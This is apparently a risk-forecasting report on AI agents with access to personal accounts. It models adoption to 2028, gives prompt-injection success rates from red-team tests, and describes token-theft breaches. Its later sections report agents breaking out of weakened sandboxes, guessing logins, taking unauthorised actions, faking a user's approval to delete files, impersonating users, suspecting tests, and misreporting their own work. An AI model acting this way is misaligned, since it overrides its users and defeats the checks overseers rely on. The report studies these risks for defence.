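| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, m | 22% | 32% | 55% |
| Adoption on one's own, p | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Imitation, q | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Share of adults, end of 2026 | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
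| **Share of adults, end of 2028** | **2.5%** | **6.1%** | **15.3%** |
| Range it stands for | Below 4% | 4% to 10% | Above 10% |
| **Probability** | **25%** | **45%** | **30%** |

For the middle case, t is 3.5 years at the end of 2028, so F is 19.0%, and 0.190 × 32% is 6.1%. If outcomes are spread evenly within the middle range, the median forecast is about 7%.

The middle case puts the share at 1.9% at the end of 2026, the same as the central estimate from company figures. This match is weaker support than it looks, because the company figures are consistent with anything from 1% to 4% and the start date is partly a matter of choice. The July 2025 start fits better than Muse's launch in September 2026, which with the same p and q would put current delegation at about 0.3%, below even the low estimate.

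Simpler methods give similar answers. A comparison with password managers suggests that the share of people who give agents any access will rise by 6 points over the two years, and the share who give them power to act will rise by 5 points, to about 7%. A comparison with aggregators gives about 6%. In the FCA's survey, 5% would "definitely" use an AI that acts with permission and 25% "probably" would, so the market researchers' default weights give 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 25, or 7%. This estimate assumes everyone knows about agents and can get one, so it may be too high for 2028.

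The high case gets slightly more weight than the low one because access to agents is growing quickly. Muse grew rapidly after its launch, and Dots became much cheaper. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can also now sign in to websites through ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password. Someone who already keeps their passwords in either one could let an agent into many accounts with very little effort. The main argument for the low case is that ChatGPT Agent lost over three-quarters of its weekly users within months.

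#### Splitting the forecast by depth

The 6.1% includes everyone whose agent can act, whether or not it asks first. Adding people whose agents can only read raises the total by a fifth, in line with the FCA's ratio of 36 to 30.

The FCA's willingness figures are less useful for agents that act without asking, because they describe what people might eventually accept, while the number of such agents in 2028 will depend mostly on default settings. The table assumes that 15% of people with an acting agent let it send, buy or transfer without asking, and then cuts that group by 15% to allow for liability. Each adult appears once, under the deepest access they have granted.

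| Deepest access, end of 2028 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 0.5% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Act after confirmation | 2.2% | 5.3% | 13.3% |
| Act without asking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| **Any standing access** | **3.0%** | **7.3%** | **18.3%** |

If agent makers let agents act without asking by default and 60% of delegators keep that setting, the "act without asking" row becomes 1.3%, 3.1% and 7.8%, and the row above it shrinks by the same amount. This possibility needs its own probability, and one in four seems reasonable because Anthropic has already made a similar change for Claude Code, but Meta still has Muse check before it buys anything.

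The read-only row is the least reliable, because fewer people may stop at read-only access than the FCA's figures suggest. British customers took up payments about as readily as data sharing, and many agents use one screen to ask for permission both to read and to act.

### Published forecasts

Most published forecasts are about shopping. Mastercard (2026) expects more than one in ten online shoppers, or over 300 million people, to use agents routinely for purchases by 2030. Four futurists made the prediction, and Mastercard sells payment services for agents. At the end of 2030, the middle case above would reach 12% of US adults, compared with 5% in the low case and 33% in the high case. Mastercard's forecast implies faster growth than the middle case, because many people who let an agent into their email will never have it buy anything.

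Mastercard also surveyed 13,000 pairs of parents and teenagers in 13 countries, mostly in Europe. It found that 27% of the teenagers and 16% of the parents were likely to use an assistant that chooses and buys under rules they set. The share of adults willing to use such an assistant will rise slowly as younger people reach adulthood. Two years of new adults make up about 3% of the adult population, so the 11-point gap between the generations would add only about 0.3 points by the end of 2028.

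Juniper Research forecasts a much steeper rise. Hello Partner's *Agentic Commerce Users Could Reach 1.3 Billion Globally by 2031* reports that Juniper expects the number of agentic commerce users to grow from just under 300 million in 2026 to 1.3 billion in 2031, and the value of their transactions from $8 billion to $3.5 trillion. According to Pipeline's *Agentic Commerce Transactions to Hit 120 Billion by 2031*, Juniper counts purchases that an agent both decides on and completes by itself, including purchases by businesses.

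Juniper's 2026 figures are hard to reconcile with that definition. Spread over 620 million transactions, $8 billion is about $13 each, while Forter's average agent order was $218. Muse accounts and OpenAI's weekly agent users total about 45 million, less than a sixth of Juniper's total, and many of those people have never bought anything through an agent. Either Juniper is counting something much broader or its starting level is too high. Either way, the 1.3 billion figure is not a guide to delegation.

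Other forecasts estimate spending. The American ones come from Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025), Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025), EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026), and a study by the consulting firm McKinsey and the shopping-centre association ICSC, described in On Tap Group's *The $1 Trillion Agentic Commerce Forecast*. BeInCrypto's *AI Agents Are Coming for Online Shopping* covers a worldwide forecast by the investment firm ARK, and Reason Why's *Casi el 4% del gasto de los consumidores a nivel global* covers another by the marketing firms WARC and PHD. The Paypers gives Mastercard's spending figure.

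| Who made the forecast | Quantity | Forecast for 2030 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | US online sales through "agentic shoppers" | $190 billion to $385 billion, 10% to 20% | Morgan Stanley |
| Bain | US online sales that agents start, influence or complete | $300 billion to $500 billion, 15% to 25% | Bain |
| EMARKETER | US "AI-driven commerce" | Nearly $300 billion, 15% of online sales | EMARKETER |
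| McKinsey and ICSC | US consumer "agentic commerce" revenue | $1 trillion | On Tap Group |
| Mastercard | Worldwide "AI-driven" consumer spending | £370 billion | The Paypers |
| WARC and PHD | Worldwide consumer spending through agents | Over $3.3 trillion, almost 4% | Reason Why |
| ARK | Worldwide online spending that agents facilitate | $8 trillion | BeInCrypto |

Both figures are global and for the same year, but ARK's is about sixteen times Mastercard's. Differences in definition probably explain much of the gap, since an agent can "facilitate" a purchase by recommending a product without any access to an account. Bain uses inconsistent definitions on the same page. It counts purchases that agents merely influence in its 15% to 25%, but concludes that AI will be "completing up to a quarter of transactions".

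Estimates of AI's current share of online sales depend heavily on the definition. EMARKETER puts AI-driven commerce at about 3% of US online sales in 2026, while Manic puts agents' share of Black Friday orders at about 0.016%. Even if each of those orders was worth 2.2 times as much as an ordinary one, as Forter's averages suggest, agents' share of spending would be about 0.04%, roughly one-eightieth of EMARKETER's figure. EMARKETER's figure covers a whole year and Manic's a single day, but that difference can't account for most of the gap.

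The low order count also raises a question about the estimate that 2% of adults already delegate. If those people shopped as much as everyone else, they would be using agents for less than 1% of their purchases. That is possible if most of them connected an agent to email, but it is also a reason to take the low case seriously.

### Errors that distort the inputs

A forecaster who mixes denominators can get a current level many times too high. Adding Muse's 10 million accounts to OpenAI's 35 million agent users and dividing by 270 million US adults gives 17%, about nine times the central estimate. That figure is too high because many of these users live outside the United States or have never given an agent power over a personal account. According to CTV News, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users already include the 35 million agent users, so adding the two numbers would count those people twice.

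A small change in question wording can matter as much as the choice of denominator. Epoch AI reports that 59.8% of male and 54.4% of female registered voters had used an AI tool in the past week. In the other survey it cites, which was also weighted to match registered voters, only 38.9% said they used AI tools at least once or twice a week. A forecaster who took the lower figure from one year and the higher one from the next would mistake the difference in wording for rapid growth.

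Another mistake is to count trials as adoption. Morgan Stanley reports that 23% of Americans made a purchase using AI in the past month, but the tiny number of agent orders implies that nearly all of these people used AI for advice and paid themselves. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first month. This count is cumulative, so it can't fall even if people try something once and never do it again. It also leaves out people who sent no messages in the 28 days after they signed up.

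Growth just after a product launch is easy to mistake for a trend. OpenAI's agents went from 6 million users on 12 July 2026 to 9 million on 16 July, or 750,000 more a day, according to 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026). At that pace they would have had about 65 million users by 29 September, nearly twice the actual number, but growth slowed to about 200,000 a day over the next five days. 董 links the surge to a new model that OpenAI released on the same day as ChatGPT Work. 字母榜 adds that OpenAI didn't say at the time what counted as an active user, or how many of the new users had moved over from the old Codex app. A forecaster should wait about three months after a launch before using its user numbers to estimate a growth rate.

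### What should move the estimate

Some news should change the forecast a lot, and some should hardly change it at all.

| News | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Meta reports how many Muse users let it send email or pay | Recalculate the current level: 20% of users would make it about 1.3% of adults, and 70% would make it about 2.9% |
| Dots keeps at least half of its first-month users after three months | Move 5 to 10 points of probability from the low case to the high case |
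| Dots loses three-quarters of them, as ChatGPT Agent did | Move 10 points from the high case to the low case |
| A major phone maker connects an agent to its owners' email by default | Raise the high case to at least 60% |
| Google and Microsoft block outside agents from email without offering their own | Raise the low case to at least 60% |
| AI sends more visitors to shopping sites | No change |

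The last row rules out some of the most widely reported figures. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to retail sites rose 91% over the year, and The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that one in five shoppers began their Cyber Week shopping with AI. Neither activity requires connecting an account. Orders that agents complete are more relevant, but Muse placed 53% of those on Forter's network, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). A problem at one company, such as Amazon's block on Muse, could sharply reduce the number of these orders even if people kept their accounts connected.

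Repeating the settings survey every year would give the best evidence. The low, middle and high cases predict 1.6%, 3.7% and 8.5% for the end of 2027. Suppose the survey finds 6%. The forecaster judges how likely a result near 6% would be if each case were true, then multiplies that likelihood by the case's probability.

| Case | Probability before | Chance of a result near 6% | Product | Probability after |
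|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 5% | 0.0125 | 5% |
| Middle | 45% | 30% | 0.1350 | 50% |
| High | 30% | 40% | 0.1200 | 45% |

Each figure in the final column is the product for that case divided by the sum of the products, 0.2675. The survey would nearly rule out the low case and raise the average forecast for the end of 2028 from about 8% to about 10%. The chances in the third column allow for errors in the model as well as in the sample. If they allowed only for sampling error, they would be far smaller for all three cases, and the forecaster would end up much too confident.

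### Scoring the forecast

Forecasters need to publish their scoring rules before the result is known. The State of AI Report did this for a prediction about shopping agents. It named the signals to watch, such as retailers' disclosures of agent purchases, and promised to grade the prediction in October 2026.

The three ranges can be scored as two yes-or-no questions. The forecast gives a 75% chance that more than 4% of adults will delegate and a 30% chance that more than 10% will. The Brier score for each question is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The forecast's total is the sum of the two scores, and lower is better. The baseline is the total for someone who knows nothing and gives each range a one-third chance.

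| Share at the end of 2028 | Forecast's score | Know-nothing score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 6% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 15% | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The forecast does clearly better than the know-nothing guess only if the result falls in the middle range. It does about as well if the result is high and worse if it is low. Scoring the two questions together also gives partial credit for near misses. If the result was 15%, someone who was sure of 4% to 10% would get a better score than someone who was sure of less than 4%.

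The score should measure the error in the level on the agreed date, because the same miss can look very different when measured as a delay. OpenAI had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). But it already had 900 million in late February, so it was perhaps only 10% to 15% short on the target date.

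One result isn't enough to tell skill from luck, so a forecaster should also publish probabilities for the end of 2027 and for each depth of access, then score all the forecasts against a baseline that assumes delegation stays at 2%. If the baseline scores better in 2027, the forecaster should lower p and q before changing the ceiling, because one more year of data will still be weak evidence of where growth will stop.

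## How often agents with access are hijacked or act against their users

To estimate the danger, a forecaster needs to know both how many people have let an agent into their accounts and how often that access goes wrong. An attacker can hijack one person's agent or steal access tokens from a company that holds thousands of them, and an agent can act against its user with no attacker involved. Laboratories have measured hijacking in detail, but the evidence on stolen tokens is a handful of incidents, and the evidence on agents acting against their users comes mostly from tests designed to provoke that behavior.

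### Hijacking one person's agent

Prompt injection takes little effort to attempt because the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. They can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of those inboxes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released in September, has unusually detailed results. Some come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in hijacking agents. Gray Swan picked 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models and tried them in 37 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it caused harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

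| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | | | 9.2% |
| Most other leading models | | | 24% to 53% |

The Claude models ran without their special defences against prompt injection, but the other companies' models may have had such defences on, so the real gap could be wider. Most people who delegate personal accounts seem to use agents from Meta or OpenAI, and Claude's low rates may not apply to those agents.

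The risk of hijacking also depends on how an agent gets into an account. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, and 0.0% of the time when it used dedicated tools. An agent that reads email after the user clicks a "connect your account" button is therefore probably safer than one that uses a logged-in browser.

#### Why the rates move so much

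An attack's success rate depends on the attacks tested as well as the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. Anthropic's September figure for the same model and number of attempts is 4.8%, on a version of the test with 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios.

Attacks that adapt to their target succeed far more often. Gray Swan also makes a program called Shade, which adjusts its attacks when they fail. In tests on coding agents, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and Gray Swan then repeated the test with a stronger version.

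| Model and attacker | Successful attempts, no special defences | Successful attempts, with injection detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, older Shade | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| Fable 5.1, stronger Shade | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Opus 5, older Shade | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Opus 5, stronger Shade | 90.9% | 18.2% |

Opus 5 looked nearly safe in one test and failed nine times in ten in another, and the main difference was the attacker. These figures are best treated as a worst case, because Shade had trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. A criminal writing to strangers doesn't know how their agents are set up, and repeated attempts increase the chance of being caught.

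All of the stronger Shade's successes against Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's product passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content blocks Fable from answering. Fable answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the planted instructions. A product can therefore fail much more often than its advertised model does.

Defences have improved quickly in some settings. In February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt, according to VentureBeat. Given up to 200 attempts, they succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a similar test in September, two of 2,800 attempts worked against Fable 5.1, in two of 14 scenarios.

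The February figures also show that compounding a single-attempt rate can overstate the risk from repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have reached 79% (1 − 0.822⁸). It took 200, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others.

The test closest to what a personal agent does used 110 web environments, with ten attempts in each. Fable 5.1 followed the planted instructions in 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.6%) without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. The true rate with auto mode on could still be as high as about 0.3% (3/1,100) if the attempts were independent. The limit rises to nearer 3% if attempts within an environment tend to succeed or fail together, because the effective sample is then nearer 110. Anthropic ran this test itself, and the attacks were first developed against an older model.

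#### Real hijackings

Criminals have already hijacked agents outside the laboratory. Stein cites cases in which they manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information or transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Calculating a rate would also require a count of the agents that faced similar attacks and ignored them. The known cases are probably an undercount, because someone whose hijacked agent forwards a few emails may never find out.

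How many attacks an ordinary person's agent encounters in a year is unknown. A 1% success rate per attack is alarming if the agent encounters an attack every day, but almost irrelevant if it encounters one every century. Attacks will probably become more frequent as agents spread, since attackers have little reason to target agents that few people use.

A defensible range for the chance that an agent obeys a planted instruction it reads is 0.05% to 5%. The low end allows for a model like Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. The high end comes from the weaker models in Gray Swan's test, where a 53% chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts implies about 5% per attempt if attempts are independent (1 − 0.47^(1/15)). A central estimate of 0.5% assumes that the agents people use are less robust than the best Claude model but have some protection around them.

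### Stealing tokens from a provider

An attacker who breaks into a company that holds access tokens doesn't have to fool any agents. The best-documented case involved Drift, a chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to clients' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records.

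The intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, in the spring of 2025. From there they reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Between 8 and 18 August they used the tokens to export data from clients' Salesforce accounts, which they searched for passwords and keys to other systems. They also read email in a small number of Google accounts connected to Drift. Google's threat intelligence team, which investigated, estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The victims included security companies such as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks.

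The breach didn't require a mistake by any of those organisations. The intruder used valid tokens, so the requests looked like Drift's normal traffic, and clients' strong passwords and login codes didn't block them. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce ended the access at once by cancelling Drift's tokens, a remedy that victims of the LastPass breach never had. However, this couldn't recover the data that had already been exported.

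This case closely matches how an agent provider could fail, though the victims were businesses. The 700 affected organisations are not equivalent to 700 consumer accounts, because one organisation's Salesforce account can hold records on thousands of people.

The closest consumer case of 2026 involves OpenClaw. Many of its users had connected their agents to Moltbook, a social network where agents post messages to each other. The cloud security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026) that anyone who knew where to look could access the site's database. The database exposed about 1.5 million tokens and 35,000 email addresses, though only about 17,000 people owned the agents.

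The Moltbook tokens gave access to the agents' Moltbook accounts, but not to their owners' inboxes or bank accounts. Wiz's researchers found the flaw and Moltbook closed it within hours, so this was an exposure, not a confirmed theft. But anyone with write access could have carried out prompt injection by changing posts that thousands of agents were reading. Some private messages also contained keys to other services.

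#### A rate for providers

Neither case gives a yearly rate, because there is no good count of how many companies hold tokens like Salesloft's. Password managers offer a rough substitute. If we assume that five large ones have each operated for ten years and that only LastPass has had its customers' vaults stolen, the rate is one theft in 50 provider-years, or 2% per provider per year.

With only one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 11% a year, even if the count of provider-years is right. Agent providers could do worse than password managers, because they hold credentials that work immediately, while password managers hold encrypted vaults. But the largest agent providers can afford better security than most companies in Salesloft's position. A range of 0.5% to 5% per provider per year is reasonable, with small start-ups that store users' tokens near the top.

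### Agents that overstep

The best-known figures on misaligned action come from tests in a sandbox, a closed computer that the agent isn't supposed to leave. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

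In another Anthropic test, which is even closer to account access, researchers gave models a task on a computer with a login screen but did not give them the password. Every Claude model tested tried to guess a login or get around the login screen in 100% of runs, and in about 20% of runs Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the test computer more seriously. The models had partly learned this in training, where some tasks had accidentally put a login screen in the way and rewarded models for getting past it. Anthropic later found that about half of its computer-use training environments either encouraged cheating or made it possible, and removed them from future training.

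Agents have also acted without authorization against real targets. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts the rate of unauthorized action at 21%, though with only 43 tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

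Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic began looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. A misaligned agent that escaped in this way could itself break into a provider.

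In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). To calculate a rate from these cases, a forecaster would need to know how many tasks those agents carried out and how many cases OpenAI missed.

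### Why a test rate isn't a rate per task

It would be easy to read "39% of scenarios" as meaning that Mythos 5 misuses credentials in two of every five jobs. But the sandbox was weakened so that there would be something to misuse. Most ordinary tasks have no stray password within reach and no reason to look for one. The rate per task is

share of tasks with an opening × chance the agent takes it × chance nothing stops it.

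The sandbox test estimates only the middle term. Suppose one task in 1,000 offers an opening and nothing blocks the agent. It would then overstep in about one task in 2,600 at the 39% rate, or about one in 32,000 at the 3.1% rate. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the answer depends on it as much as on anything Anthropic measured.

The range of published rates shows how much the setting matters.

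| Setting | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Login screen, no password supplied | Any attempt to guess or get around the login | 100% of runs, all models tested |
| Weakened sandbox | Using outside credentials or files | 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 |
| UK cybersecurity tests, safeguards off | Acting without authorisation | 21% of 43 tests, Mythos 5 |
| Training of Mythos 5.1 | Using or looking for credentials it shouldn't have, including failed attempts | 0.43% of episodes |
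| Use of Fable 5.1 inside Anthropic | Getting around a restriction | Under 0.01% of monitored completions |

The last row is the closest to a rate from real-world use. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce dozens during a task. If a task takes 50 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion is at most about 0.5% per task (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰).

Some of the individual cases are more worrying than the rate. In one, a system required the user's explicit approval before deleting anything, and Fable 5.1 got past this by inventing a quotation in which the user gave permission. In another, it claimed to be the user to get a second agent to post a review, but Anthropic's automatic check blocked the attempt. If an agent can fake the user's approval, requiring confirmation before it acts protects the user only when the confirmation goes through a channel the agent can't write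 to.

In these cases, the agent was trying to finish what the user had asked for, and Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions. The rate therefore measures overstepping and is a poor guide to how often an agent would steal from or sabotage its user. Overstepping can still do harm when the account holds money.

#### The choice of denominator

The measured rate of intrusions depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three intrusions, or about one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth intrusion and widens the search to about 481 million transcripts, which lowers the rate to about one in 120 million.

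The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mostly because the wider search included many transcripts unrelated to hacking. Neither rate fits a personal agent, because a task such as canceling a subscription involves none of the conditions present in all four cases. Claude was working on a hacking exercise without the usual safeguards, and it had been told that it had no internet access when a configuration error had left it connected.

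#### Reasons the field rate could be higher

Tests can also make agents look safer than they are. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in a British government test, an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in someone's inbox. This could explain part of the fall from 39% to 3.1%, but the fall is so large that better training more likely explains most of it.

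Monitoring also misses some incidents. In its first search for intrusions, Anthropic overlooked the set of transcripts containing the fourth one, and outside testers, rather than the company's internal evaluations, caught several of the recent incidents. Anthropic also rates Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at completing a hidden side task without detection. The 0.01% figure counts only what the monitor detected, among staff who know these systems far better than the public does.

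A defensible estimate is that personal agents overstep in a way that affects one of the user's accounts in 0.001% to 0.1% of tasks. The high end is a fifth of the 0.5% ceiling, on the assumption that most workarounds are blocked or harmless. The low end rests on the assumption that chances to overstep arise in fewer than one task in 1,000 and that safeguards stop some of the attempts.

### Plain mistakes

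Agents also make mistakes without breaking any rule, such as booking the wrong date or archiving an important email. Stein cites agents in commercial use that accidentally deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. An emptied inbox looks much the same to the user whether the agent misunderstood the request or ignored it.

Mistakes are almost certainly the most common failure, but nobody has a good rate for consequential ones in personal accounts. Anthropic's internal monitoring found erratic behaviour, such as replacing a web address with one that had the wrong ending, in under 0.001% of completions. That figure is far too low as an estimate of all mistakes, because the monitoring was for detecting agents that evade restrictions and would miss ordinary errors such as buying shoes in the wrong size.

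In one set of training tasks, Mythos 5.1's final report clearly contradicted what it had done in 0.18% of episodes. This is a rough floor for the error rate, because it leaves out errors that an agent reports honestly or never notices. A forecaster could defend an estimate that agents make mistakes the user would want undone in 0.2% to 5% of tasks. The upper end is a judgement about long jobs on unfamiliar websites. Most of these mistakes will be easy to fix, and unlike hijackings, they aren't concentrated in the accounts with the most money.

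### The rates and their units

The rates in the table below have different units, so they can't be added or ranked as they stand. An event with a 2% chance per provider per year could affect millions of people at once, while a mistake in 1% of tasks affects one person at a time.

| Failure | Unit | Quality of the evidence | Central estimate | Defensible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys a planted instruction | Per attack the agent reads | Good for Claude in tests, weaker for other agents | 0.5% | 0.05% to 5% |
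| Agent meets such an attack | Attacks per delegator per year | None, an assumption | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| Thieves take tokens from a provider | Per provider per year | Poor, one event in an assumed 50 provider-years | 2% | 0.5% to 5% |
| Agent oversteps in a user's account | Per task | Fair for overstepping in general, poor for personal accounts | 0.01% | 0.001% to 0.1% |
| Agent makes a mistake the user would want undone | Per task | Poor, with only a rough floor | 1% | 0.2% to 5% |

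The second row is most worth replacing. Email providers already scan incoming mail for spam and fraud, so one could replace that row by counting how many messages with planted instructions reach inboxes that an agent can read.

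## From delegation rates to the number of accounts at risk

To turn these failure rates into numbers of people and accounts, a forecaster has to combine them with exposure, meaning how many accounts a failure could reach and what it could do in them. The simplest measure of exposure is

grants at risk = people × share who delegate × accounts per delegator.

If 10% of 260 million US adults delegate, and each gives agents access to three accounts, there are 26 million delegators and 78 million access grants. The 260 million is the 2022 adult population, and using today's 270 million would raise both totals by about 4%. The 10% rate is the boundary between the middle and high ranges of the forecast for the end of 2028, so the example is on the pessimistic side. With 270 million adults, there would be about 20 million grants in the low case, 49 million in the middle case and 124 million in the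 high case.

Three accounts per delegator is an assumption that would fit someone who connects an inbox, a calendar and a payment wallet. If that person connects the same accounts to a second agent, there are six grants but still three accounts. Grants are the better unit for assessing a failure at one provider, because each provider has its own access to the accounts.

### Grants that outlive their use

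A forecaster can also estimate the number of open grants from how quickly people create them:

open grants = new grants per month × average life in months.

If people create two million grants a month and each lasts 18 months before it expires or the user revokes it, 36 million are open at any time. If agents use four million of those in a given week, the other 32 million would still work for a thief who stole the tokens, so a count of weekly users would miss most of the grants at risk.

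This second example has a smaller stock than the first. Keeping 78 million grants open would take about 4.3 million new ones a month. A forecaster with both a settings survey and providers' records could calculate the stock each way and look for the error if the results differed.

The formula holds only when the number of new grants per month is steady. If that number has been doubling every year and has just reached two million, only about 22 million grants are open, because people created far fewer per month a year ago. The number of open grants will keep rising for 18 months even if the monthly number of new grants stops growing today.

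The 18 months is a guess, but Mint's history suggests that many connections outlast people's interest in the product. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) counts dormant permissions as exposure in its model. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System but give only their own views. They compare dormant permissions to unused credit lines, which banks must partly count as exposure because customers may draw on them in a crisis. Similarly, an attacker may use permissions that the user's agent hasn't touched for months.

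Nagaraj and Lee calculate an agent's expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", which is how much the action can reach. Severity depends on how much of the harm people can repair. If there is an 80% chance of noticing the harm in time and a 50% chance of then reversing it, 40% of the harm is recoverable and 60% remains.

Multiplying three averages underestimates expected harm when the same event makes all three worse. A skilled attacker, for example, makes harm more likely, hides the evidence and gets into more accounts. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. They chose the inputs for illustration, so 2.1 is not a correction factor for real agents, but multiplying the averages would underestimate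 harm for real agents too.

### One provider or five

Suppose each provider has a 2% chance per year of a compromise that gives an attacker every grant the provider holds. The expected loss is 0.02 × 78 million, or 1.56 million grants a year, whether one provider holds all 78 million or five hold equal shares.

The pattern of losses is very different, though. With one provider, there is a 2% chance of losing all 78 million grants and a 98% chance of losing none. With five independent providers, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, but each compromise affects only 15.6 million grants. The chance that all five are compromised in the same year is about one in 312 million.

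Smaller, more frequent losses are probably better than rare, large ones. If the 26 million delegators are split evenly among the five providers and each uses only one, a compromise at one provider would affect 5.2 million people instead of all 26 million. Banks and email providers can more easily help the smaller group secure their accounts, and those people can switch to an agent that still works.

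This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that every provider has the same 2% risk. If one large provider had a 0.5% risk and five small ones had 5% each, splitting the market among the small ones would raise the expected loss tenfold, from 0.39 million grants to 3.9 million. Nagaraj and Lee point to an opposing effect, which is that a bigger provider is a more attractive target if an attack costs about the same however many users the target has. There is too little evidence to say which effect is stronger, so the examples below keep 2% for every provider.

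Providers in real markets also have unequal shares. If five providers have shares of 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the variance of losses is the same as with about 2.4 equal providers (1 divided by the sum of the squared shares).

### Flaws that providers share

Providers may use the same model, cloud host, software library or password manager, so one flaw can compromise several of them. The effect on the variance of yearly losses, compared with a single provider, is

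1/n + (1 − 1/n)r,

where n is the number of equal providers and r is the correlation between their failures. The correlation is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

If a quarter of each provider's 2% risk comes from a flaw common to all five, there is a 0.5% chance per year that all of them fail at once, and r is about 0.25.

| | One provider | Five independent providers | Five with a shared flaw |
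|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 1.56 million grants | 1.56 million | 1.56 million |
| Chance of any loss | 2% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Chance of losing all 78 million | 2% | 1 in 312 million | About 1 in 200 |
| Variance compared with one provider | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The shared flaw makes a total loss about 1.6 million times as likely as it would be with independent providers. Adding providers helps little. With 100 providers and the same correlation, the variance falls from 0.4 to 0.26, and it cannot fall below 0.25 however many are added.

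*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of insurance for AI agents, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply 80% of the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most agents. Dozens of agent brands could therefore depend on three companies' models, so a forecaster who counted brands would overestimate n.

#### Evidence that AI systems fail together

The same variance formula appears in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* by Ross, So and colleagues (2026). They gave seven language models 64 stock-trading scenarios and recorded what each would buy or sell. They then removed the part of each response explained by the gap between the stock's price and its true value, and measured how similar the models' remaining behaviour was.

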